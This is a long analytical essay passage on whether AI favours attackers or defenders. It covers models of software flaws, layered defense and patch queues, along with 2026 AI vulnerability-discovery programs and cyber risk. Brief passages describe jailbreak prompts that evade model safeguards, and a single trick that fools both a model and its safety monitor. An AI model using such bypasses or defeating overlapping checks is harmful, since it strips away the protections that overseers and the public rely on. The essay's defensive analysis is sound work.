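Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern, in which growth first helps the attacker and then the defender:

- **Local defense superiority:** an attack achieves almost nothing at any point where the defender provides maximum coverage.
- **Defensive saturation:** with enough investment, the defender can provide maximum coverage at every point.
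- **Gap exploitation:** at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to achieve something significant at one or more points, because it covers them much better than the defender does.
- **Aggregative success:** the whole attack achieves almost nothing if it fails everywhere, and something significant if it succeeds anywhere.

Software with a fixed number of flaws meets all four. Missile defense probably does not. Suppose that an attacker fires A missiles at a warship and the ship fires D interceptors, shared evenly among the missiles. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P, and a missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

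Expected hits = Q × A × (1 - P)^(D/A)

If a ship fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor works 80 percent of the time, 4 percent of the missiles get through. If all of those hit, 25 missiles produce one hit on average and 250 produce ten. Growth on both sides therefore helps the attacker, because hits keep rising even when interceptors increase in proportion to missiles.

The ship could escape this pattern only by surrounding itself with enough interceptors to block every path to it. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, even with an unlimited supply, because the interceptors would get in one another's way and destroy one another. The second condition therefore probably fails. They find the condition more plausible for defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several targets in turn, but they are far from certain.

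They left attacks with pathogens for later work. The second condition again looks like the hardest to meet, because an attacker can choose among many pathogens and a vaccine usually protects against only one. Clean indoor air comes closer to saturation, since a filter does not have to be designed for a particular pathogen.

### When new gaps keep appearing

The formula for software flaws assumes that nobody adds new flaws while the search continues. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that any fixed system has a finite number of flaws. But companies keep changing their software, and AI lets them write much more of it. Lohn observes that the supply of flaws is probably finite, but people keep discovering them at a rate consistent with an infinite supply. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated search to decisively favor defense only if defenders can find most of their flaws faster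 than new ones arrive.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, compare a fixed system with a growing one. They focus mainly on attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They prove that defenders will eventually block every attack in a finite set if three things are true: each remaining attack always has at least some minimum chance of discovery in the next round of testing, every discovery leads to a repair that works, and later updates never undo earlier repairs.

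If there are N possible attacks and that minimum chance is ε, defenders can be sure of having blocked them all, with a probability of at least 1 - δ, after

t = ln(N/δ) / ε

rounds. With 10,000 possible attacks and a 1 percent chance of finding each one per round, 99 percent confidence takes about 1,380 rounds. With a million possible attacks it takes about 1,840, so a hundredfold increase in the number of attacks adds only a third to the time. The least discoverable attack matters much more. If the minimum chance of discovery falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the time required increases tenfold.

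In a growing system, by contrast, the list of possible attacks may never end. Suppose defenders block one attack per round, in order. After 100 rounds they have blocked the first 100, and they will eventually block any given attack on the list, but if the list is endless, some attacks will always remain unblocked. Majumdar and Chavan therefore distinguish between eventual protection against each attack and complete protection at any one time. The distinction matters for catastrophic misuse because a malicious person needs only one gap that is open at the time of the attack.

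Their three conditions are also hard to meet. A filter that blocks one malicious prompt may let a reworded version through, and further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. If defenders lose old repairs as they add new ones, even a finite system may never be fully protected.

#### Races between discovery, repair and attack

When flaws keep arriving, the number open at a typical moment is more useful to know than when the last one will disappear. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats flaws as a queue that they join when they arrive and leave when defenders repair them or attackers use them. In one example, AI makes flaws arrive four times as fast and speeds up attack and defense by the same factor. The typical number of open flaws does not change, because each one stays open for a quarter as long on average.

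Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, reach a less reassuring result by adding a feature of real attacks, which is that attackers attract more attackers. In their main model, each person exploiting a flaw draws in others at rate λ, and leaves after using the flaw, at rate θ. The number of attackers therefore tends to grow at rate λ - θ. The expected number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if this growth rate is lower than both of the following:

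- the rate at which defenders discover each flaw
- the defenders' spare repair capacity, meaning the rate at which they can repair flaws minus the rate at which new flaws arrive

If either condition fails, the expected number of attacks becomes infinite, because a few flaws stay open so long and attract so many attackers that they raise the average without limit. This does not mean that every flaw attracts endless attacks.

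Cosandal and colleagues give an example in which AI improves attack and defense by the same proportion but still pushes the system over this threshold, because the attackers' growth overtakes the defenders' rate of discovery. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each attacker attracts three others a week and leaves at a rate of two a week, so attackers grow at a net rate of one, while defenders discover flaws at a rate of two. If AI doubles both the attraction of new attackers and the rate of discovery, the attackers' net growth rate becomes six minus two, or four, and the defenders' rate of discovery also becomes four. The defenders lose their lead, which they would have kept if AI had also doubled the rate at which attackers leave.

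In the model, defenders with a limited budget do best when their rate of discovery equals their spare repair capacity. If they have ten units of capacity to divide between discovery and repair, and four new flaws arrive each week, they should put three units into discovery and seven into repair. Four of the repair units then handle the new arrivals, and the other three handle the flaws that defenders discover. Spending everything on AI that finds flaws would only add to the repair backlog.

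Endless growth in the number of attackers is an extreme assumption, and Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which attackers gradually lose interest in each flaw. Neither version directly addresses rare malicious actors, who may not share their discoveries with a crowd, but both show why equal access to AI does not guarantee an equal result. Defenders also tend to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI tools have no standard quality checks, which makes it hard for defenders to use them in critical sectors, where reliability is essential. Attackers do not have this problem, since a tool that fails nine times out of ten may still be useful to them.

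### Lohn's model of layered defense

Defenders who cannot find every flaw can put several barriers in an attacker's way, a strategy known as defense in depth. A company might use passwords, firewalls, limits on what each employee can open, and software that looks for unusual activity. An intruder who gets past one still has to get past the others.

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks how well this works if AI lets attackers make an enormous number of different attempts. His basic formula is

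L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N

Here n is the number of layers and p is the probability that any one layer fails to stop an attack. N is the number of attempts (not the number of flaws, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula), and L is the probability that at least one attempt gets past every layer. A single attempt gets past all n layers with probability p^n, and L then follows from the same calculation that gives the chance of at least one success among many attackers.

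Lohn's example uses weak layers that each fail 43 percent of the time. Ten of them hold the risk of a breach to about 0.1 percent against five attempts. The formula gives the number of layers needed to keep the risk at or below roughly that level as attempts multiply:

| Independent attempts | Layers needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 17 |
| 1 million | 25 |
| 1 trillion | 41 |

Each added layer cuts an attempt's chance of success by more than half, so attackers have to more than double their attempts to offset it. Defenders could also improve the layers they already have. Ten layers would keep the risk at the same level against a million attempts if each layer failed about 13 percent of the time instead of 43 percent.

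Layered defenses provide the best mathematical argument for the defending majority. A society richer than its attackers can afford another layer, and the attackers need more than twice as many attempts to keep the same chance of success. Layers can also differ in strength without harm, unlike protection across separate sites. If one layer always fails and another never does, no attack succeeds, because every attacker has to get past both.

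#### Faster attacks

Layers can also help by slowing attackers down. In a second version of the model, attackers can eventually break through every layer, but each one gives defenders more time to notice the intrusion and stop it. If attackers break through layers twice as fast and defenders also detect them twice as fast, a single attack is no more likely to succeed than before, but attackers have time for twice as many attacks.

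When attackers and defenders speed up equally, a few more layers of defense keep the risk of a breach from rising. In one of Lohn's examples, 1,000 attackers each have 100,000 times as long as it takes to beat one layer. By his formula, keeping the risk of a breach at 0.1 percent takes about 25 layers, or about 39 if both sides become a million times faster. A change in relative speed matters far more. If attackers doubled their speed and defenders did not speed up, the number of layers needed would roughly double. An organization that takes months to approve a new security tool could therefore lose more from that delay than from a huge rise in the number of attacks.

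#### Attackers who learn

In Lohn's third version, attackers can learn from failure. An attacker keeps trying to break a layer until he succeeds, and that layer stays broken for him while he works on the next one. Defenders may detect him on any attempt, and if they do, they repair everything he has broken and he has to start again.

Suppose 100,000 attackers face 15 layers of defense, each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and defenders detect 5 percent of attempts. Lohn calculates that the chance of at least one breach is just under 5 percent. Doubling the layers to 30 would reduce that chance to about one in 100 million.

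These figures are too optimistic because the formula assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts. Some attackers will break a layer on the first or second try, and they are the most likely to escape detection. In this example, each attempt is as likely to break the layer as to expose the attacker, so he has a roughly even chance of beating each layer before defenders catch him. His chance of beating 15 layers in a row is about 1 in 22,000. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five should succeed, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99 percent.

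Lohn's general conclusion still holds after this correction. It takes 22 layers instead of 15 to bring the risk below 5 percent, and 30 layers reduce it to about 0.02 percent. His model also leaves out one advantage for defenders. When they respond to one attacker by changing a password or repairing a program, they may stop others who were relying on the same weakness.

### Flaws that defeat several layers at once

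All of these results assume that the layers fail independently. Extra layers add much less protection if a single flaw can defeat several of them at once, as when the same key opens two locks. This is called a common-mode failure.

The following illustration is not from Lohn's paper. Suppose that each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a common-mode failure that opens every layer. With a million attempts, the chance that at least one finds it is

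1 - (1 - 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

The risk in this formula does not depend on the number of layers. Twenty-five layers, which held the risk to less than 0.1 percent when they were independent, now leave it at 63 percent, and so would a thousand. When each layer fails 43 percent of the time, the first 16 or so provide most of the protection. After that, an attacker is more likely to find the shared flaw than to beat the layers one by one. To return the risk to 0.1 percent, defenders would have to make the shared flaw a thousand times harder to find.

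Real systems have flaws of this kind. Lohn cites Log4j and Heartbleed, vulnerabilities in software that large parts of the internet relied on. Two security products from different companies may look independent but contain the same component. He also warns that if AI writes a growing share of the world's code, it could repeat the same mistake in many places. But developers could also ask AI to vary its designs, which is difficult to arrange among human programmers.

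Experiments support the worry about repeated mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test by Knight and Leveson, who compared programs that people had written independently for the same job. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs from 23 models and again found substantial shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues tested 12 models on 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

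These experiments measured ordinary programming errors. A skilled attacker searches for shared flaws deliberately, which could make joint failures more likely. The experiments do not show that different kinds of defense fail together, and a locked door and a software filter have less in common than two programs written to the same specification. The results are most worrying for a plan in which AI writes the software, checks it for flaws and watches for intruders, especially if one model does all three.

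AI developers rely on layers of defense too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single safety technique is reliable enough, so extremely high safety usually requires several. It compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others. This works only if the holes are in different places. If the same trick can get one model to give dangerous advice and a second model to approve it, the second model adds little protection.

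Attackers can have the same problem as defenders whose defenses are alike. Lohn notes that a worm, which is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, may attack a target thousands of times and fail every time for the same reason, so all those attempts are worth little more than one. AI could make attempts more varied, but attackers who all use the same few models may still think of similar attacks, which would help defenders.

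### Building protection first

If equal growth passes through a dangerous stage, defenders could try to get through it before attackers do. In a system with ten flaws, if each side finds nine, the attacker has 0.9 unpatched flaws on average. If defenders find nine when the attacker has found only one, that average falls to 0.1. If defenders find all ten first, the attacker never gets an unpatched flaw.

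Bostrom proposed a general version of this strategy in 2002, which he called differential technological development. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. The order matters even if people will eventually invent every possible technology. Ideally a protective technology arrives before the threat it protects against. If it comes later, a shorter delay is better. For example, Bostrom would discourage work on laser methods of enriching uranium, which could make nuclear weapons easier to build, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

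This strategy requires some ability to predict which technologies will be dangerous. Bostrom admits that it makes no sense in his original urn metaphor, where the color of each ball is a complete surprise. He therefore supposes that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their color before anyone draws them.

#### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a related idea that he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He introduced it in *My techno-optimism*, an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) writes that he wants faster progress, mainly in technologies that protect people rather than harm them and spread power rather than concentrate it.

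Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". This sets him apart from people who would give governments strong control over AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Defensive Accelerationism*, he is wary of such control because powerful political leaders deliberately carried out many of history's worst catastrophes. It also sets him apart from LeCun and Zuckerberg, who expect defenders to win by having better or more powerful AI. A vaccine or an air filter, for example, can protect people even if the attacker has the better AI.

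He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. People carry devices that detect the virus in the air, buildings filter their air, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 percent of people follow advice to wear a mask when their device beeps and stay home if they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months. He is aiming for protection that does not depend on finding the attacker or on everyone's cooperation. The story illustrates that goal but is not evidence that such a defense would work.

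#### Whether there is time

The criticism Buterin found most convincing came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that his plan might succeed if very powerful AI were 50 years away, but that it could be only a few years away. In that case, they said, accelerating good technologies would not be enough, and someone would also have to slow down the dangerous ones. Bostrom's principle already includes slowing dangerous technologies, but Buterin's first essay had said little about how to do it.

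Buterin accepted the point and proposed two responses. The first is to make AI users legally liable for harm, along with the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service, because a user may be anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI takes over that equipment and uses it to cause a disaster. That would give many organizations a reason to improve their security, which would help even against an attacker who expects to die and so is hard to deter.

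The second response, if liability is not enough, is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. Buterin argues that a year of preparation in an emergency could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. But a pause would also deprive defenders of most of their computing power, including what they need to find flaws or design vaccines. It would help them only if they could use the time in other ways, such as installing existing repairs and air filters.

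The 2023 essay supports his optimism with examples such as smog, acid rain and ozone damage, which one generation of technology caused and the next helped to fix. Those problems lasted for years, so people had time to respond. They are weak evidence about harm that a single event could cause in full.

#### When one defense weakens another

The 2026 essay about Countryland and its neighbors warns against relying mainly on defensive acceleration, because protection in one conflict can make another worse. Countryland's walls, for example, left a neighbor freer to release a disease. Defensive preparations can also frighten a rival. If Nationplace stockpiles military equipment to protect itself from Countryland, Stateground may feel exposed and build weapons for an attack. The essay recommends putting more effort into alliances and into institutions that investigate threats, and choosing defensive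 technologies more carefully.

This criticism is strongest for conflicts between states. Installing air filters in a hospital does not provoke a lone attacker into an arms race. The walls example also depends on an attacker who wants to protect his own people, and some members of the apocalyptic residual have no such wish.

Buterin's emphasis on sharing technology widely is a partial reply. The walls were dangerous because they protected one side from an army without making the disease any less deadly to the people inside. Vaccines and clean air available everywhere would make the same weapon less effective against everyone. But wide sharing does not solve the problem for tools that help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds flaws helps whoever runs it, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, spreading it before defenders can find most of their flaws would help attackers.

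Bostrom thinks better planning cannot always make defenses sufficient. Some protective technologies may be much harder to develop than the weapons they are meant to stop, and some weapons may keep their advantage over defenses even after both sides have developed everything they can. In those cases, building protection first would delay a catastrophe but not be enough to prevent one.

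## Cyber attack: whether defenders can use a head start

Software is where defenders have come closest to building protection first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, but did not release it to the public. This gave those organizations a head start, which is the time between defenders gaining a capability and attackers gaining it.

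A head start protects only the organizations that install fixes before attackers catch up. Someone has to find a flaw and report it to the software's developers, the developers have to release a fix, and each organization that runs the software has to install it. Suppose that finding, reporting and fixing a flaw take two months in total, and that attackers catch up after six. A company that installs the fix within a week finishes almost four months ahead of them. A hospital that takes a year to install it finishes in month 14, after eight months of exposure. If AI halves the first two months to one, the hospital is still exposed for seven months.

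### Why well-funded developers get new abilities first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain where head starts come from. In their model, an AI system's performance p depends on i, the money its developer spends on computing:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As chips improve, a dollar buys more computing operations, and as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces better performance. This has two effects. The access effect is that any given level of performance gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget buys better performance. By the time a small group can afford last year's best model, the biggest spenders have a better one, so the biggest spenders tend to reach new capabilities first, including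 dangerous ones.

This supports Zuckerberg's expectation that defenders will have more intelligence to work with, but only if everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms and extra performance keeps being useful. If it stops being useful beyond some point, smaller groups catch up. A developer can also lose its lead by publishing its model. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use their models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but they warn that better models may not be enough in fields such as biotechnology.

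Staying ahead also matters less than it seems, because an attacker only needs a model good enough to break into a particular system. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier, which moves, and policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid. A fixed capability may be extremely expensive at first, but the cost of AI is falling so fast that it soon becomes widely available. Toner therefore thinks trying to restrict it forever would be ineffective and invasive.

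Toner proposes that defenders use the "adaptation buffer", the limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers cannot yet do it. Defenders could spend it training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest AI into widely used security products and planning how to recover from a major attack. Governments and companies could lengthen the buffer by temporarily delaying the release of dangerous capabilities or by forecasting them earlier. Toner does not promise that this will work, because the buffer may be too short, overhauling the security of infrastructure may prove extremely difficult, and a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking.

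### How long the buffer lasts

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of defenders' head start. In the latest estimate for cyber abilities, dated October 16, 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

Other estimates are similar. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, in the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and from just under seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model from February 2026, four months older. For AI abilities in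 general, Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026.

The estimated lag of open models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

An average lag also obscures sudden jumps in ability. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. If open-weight models catch up with it after the usual six or seven months, the head start that began in April 2026 lasts until October or November. If they instead follow the older trend, it lasts until about the middle of 2027. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results which of these would happen.

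The head start is already over for one task. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Some attackers may also get closed-model abilities sooner than the lag implies, by stealing a model or getting around its safeguards.

### What early access achieved in 2026

Anthropic called its early-access program Project Glasswing. Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that about 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 flaws in the first two months. Anthropic wrote that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Rescorla writes that Mozilla used the model to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.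 These companies are well placed to use a head start because each can find a flaw in its own product, write the fix and send it to customers.

No outsider can measure how much this achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the project's results, points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without adding them to any public count. The public figures cover only the open-source projects that Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals as of November 2:

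| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in the maintainers' own version | 629 |

The steps are not a simple sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went directly to maintainers and some of those may be false alarms. But the large drop comes after discovery. By May 22, according to the dashboard text quoted by Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97. Over roughly the next five months, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more and maintainers fixed about 530 more. The share fixed doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of unfixed reports tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

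#### Two counts of the same fixes

The security company VulnCheck was much more critical. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public register of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the counts for the rest: 4,866 more reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn.

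It isn't clear why the ledger shows 217 fixes when Anthropic's dashboard shows 629. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar mismatch in September, with 202 in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard, and suspected careless record-keeping. Another possible reason is that the ledger reveals details of a flaw only after a waiting period, so some fixed flaws may still be listed as reported. VulnCheck traced 442 officially recorded flaws to Anthropic, so 217 probably undercounts the project's contribution.

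VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, a success rate of about 0.6 percent. It is unfair to blame the maintainers for that rate, since Anthropic had not yet told them about most of the findings. The rate is a fairer criticism of the whole process. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that a shortage of people to check the findings is slowing the work.

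An unfixed report is not always a danger. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had published 34 of them by November. Of those 34, he had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as low severity, and still had nine to assess. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. A released fix doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it, so neither 217 nor 629 is a count of computers made safer.

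The backlog is most worrying if attackers are finding the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe model overlapping discoveries as good for defenders because they assume that defenders repair whatever they find. When repairs take months, though, an attacker may find a flaw that defenders know about but have not yet fixed. The 1,654 duplicates suggest that overlap is common, although some may be flaws that Claude reported twice. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

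#### Whether AI can write the fixes

If repair is the bottleneck, AI might help with that too. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible "self-healing network", in which organizations use AI to find and fix flaws in the software they run without waiting for the vendor. This would help small organizations most, because they can't afford their own research teams.

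The first tests are discouraging. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to fix six serious and complex flaws from real software. Few of the fixes closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Six deliberately hard cases can't show how AI performs on ordinary flaws, and newer models will probably do better. For now, skilled people still need to check the fixes, and too few people have the skills to do it.

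### What 100,000 recorded flaws can show

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of flaws published in the main public register during 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives VulnCheck's count of 100,222 by November 13 and another tracker's count of 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

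Most of the newly recorded flaws were probably in the software already, and finding them is the first step toward fixing them, so a doubling in recorded flaws doesn't mean that software became twice as dangerous. Part of the increase also comes from more organizations being able to issue entries. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks these figures, gives this as its reason for not dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded.

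If the steady 1.4 percent exploitation rate applies to both years, attackers exploited about 670 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026, about twice as many. Additions to a narrower list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency grew more slowly. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by November 27, up 45 percent from 224 in 2025. Both measures suggest that attackers are exploiting more flaws than before, even if they are not exploiting a larger share.

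In the same data, attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a similar rate in July for AI-discovered flaws in general, and a VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was so far helping research more than attacks. Garrity takes the low rate as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but a successful head start would also produce a low rate, because flaws that defenders fix quickly are of little use to attackers.

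None of these figures includes flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret. The figures also count every exploited flaw equally, whether it closes a shop for a day or shuts down a hospital. For catastrophic misuse, a single flaw in software that every electricity company runs could matter more than the other 1,400, yet it would barely change an annual percentage.

### The organizations that finish last

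According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), most cyber attacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet fixed. Organizations can be slow to fix flaws because they often need to test a fix first in case it crashes their systems. Many fixes also require shutting something down, which a hospital or water company can't do whenever it likes.

AI is making these delays more dangerous, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, and AI can speed up building an exploit for it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2017 study which found that building a working exploit for a known flaw took about three weeks on average. Axios reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 recent fixes for the core of Windows, and the model built eight working exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. It failed on the other 13, so a fix does not always reveal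 enough to build an exploit. But organizations that haven't installed a fix can now lose their head start within a day of its release.

#### How the slowest can lose while the average improves

Suppose 100 electricity companies each take 60 days to install a fix, and attackers need 90 days to exploit the flaw. No company is exposed. AI then helps 90 of the companies cut their time to 10 days, while the other ten still take 60. The average falls from 60 days to 15, but if attackers now need only 30 days, the ten slow companies are exposed for 30 days each time, even though they are no slower than before.

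Murphy and Stone call such companies trailing-edge organizations, and there are many of them. Worldwide spending on cyber defense was projected to reach $213 billion in 2025, but the spending was very uneven. A UK government survey found that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Many businesses also run old or custom-built software, so better products from Google or Microsoft protect only part of what they use.

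Their neglect may have made sense until recently. Skilled attackers were scarce, and a criminal would not spend more on an attack than he expected to gain. Suppose an attack on a small company has a 2 percent chance of stealing $10,000, for an average gain of $200. If the attack takes $500 worth of skilled work, it loses money on average. If AI cuts that to $50, the attack becomes profitable, and the company becomes a target without having changed anything. Murphy and Stone expect spending on defense to rise in response, but probably only after substantial damage. Companies tend to invest in security after an attack, which is tolerable when the loss is recoverable.

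Their economic argument applies mainly to criminals. Someone who wants mass harm doesn't care whether an attack pays, so low profits never protected a badly defended water company from such a person. The company was protected because such people are rare and seldom skilled enough. AI directly reduces the skill an attack requires, and by making attacks cheaper, it also lets one person try many targets instead of a few.

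#### Rescorla's assessment

In his July 2026 draft, Rescorla concludes that attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time. He expects them to have similar tools, find many of the same flaws and exploit them before organizations can install fixes. Mozilla's success doesn't change his mind, because most software developers did not have Mozilla's early access to Mythos. He recommends that governments concentrate money and help on the software that runs hospitals, transport, power and water, and on widely used open-source programs that have no large company behind them.

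Open-weight models complicate this, because slow defenders can use them too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, an AI safety researcher, calls that overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own. Delangue's example shows that an open model can be useful in an emergency, but Hugging Face is an AI company with engineers who know how to use one, and a typical slow defender lacks that expertise.

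### Removing flaws for good

Rescorla describes an argument by Mozilla's Holley that defenders will eventually reach defensive saturation, where AI-based tools have removed every defect. Rescorla accepts that this may happen, but not soon.

Defenders could move faster by rewriting old programs in languages that rule out common types of error. This used to be too expensive for most software. In 2026, the developers of a program called Bun used AI to rewrite it in one such language, Rust, in less than two weeks. Rescorla is unsure how much safety this adds, because engineers cannot carefully review so much new code and have to trust the AI that wrote it.

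Formal verification could supply some of that trust. It proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, whereas ordinary testing can only try some of them. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Verifying even a small operating system core, seL4, once took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing flaws it found.

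This is the most encouraging development for the defending majority in this field, because a better attacking AI can't find an error that a correct proof has excluded. But a proof covers only the property that was proved. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and their input stays below a set size. It does not show that the same library is safe in larger programs or with longer inputs, and it would not stop an intruder who has stolen an employee's password. The 123 libraries are also a tiny part of the world's software. Trailing-edge organizations would still have to install the verified versions, so the benefit would reach them last.

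#### Weaknesses in cryptography

Proofs about software also depend on the cryptography it uses, because a proof that a program carries out a method correctly would not help if the method itself were weak. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, protects bank transfers, remote logins and most internet traffic. It also protects software updates, since a computer uses a digital signature to check that an update comes from the developer. A serious weakness in a widely used method would be a common-mode failure on a very large scale.

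Anthropic and OpenAI have told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they found. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their research in this area and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on December 5. They wrote that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, that access to the findings was restricted, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

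The companies have not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the weaknesses are. The weaknesses may affect a little-used method or only reduce a large margin of safety. If they affect a common method, the defenders' head start will depend on secrecy and on how soon someone else makes the same discovery. Replacing a common method could take far longer than an ordinary software update, because banks, governments and device makers would all have to switch while still being able to communicate with one another. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but argues against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

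### Whether a cyber attack alone could cause a catastrophe

Past cyber attacks suggest that even capable attackers find it hard to cause mass death. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but workers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. In 2017, the NotPetya program spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Western governments blamed both attacks on Russia, a state with large resources.

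People who doubt that cyber attacks could do much worse can point out that engineers can disconnect a computer, erase it and restore it from a copy. Different power companies use different equipment, so a method that works against one may fail against another. To reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation, attackers would probably have to keep food, water and power from much of the world for months while millions of people worked to bring them back.

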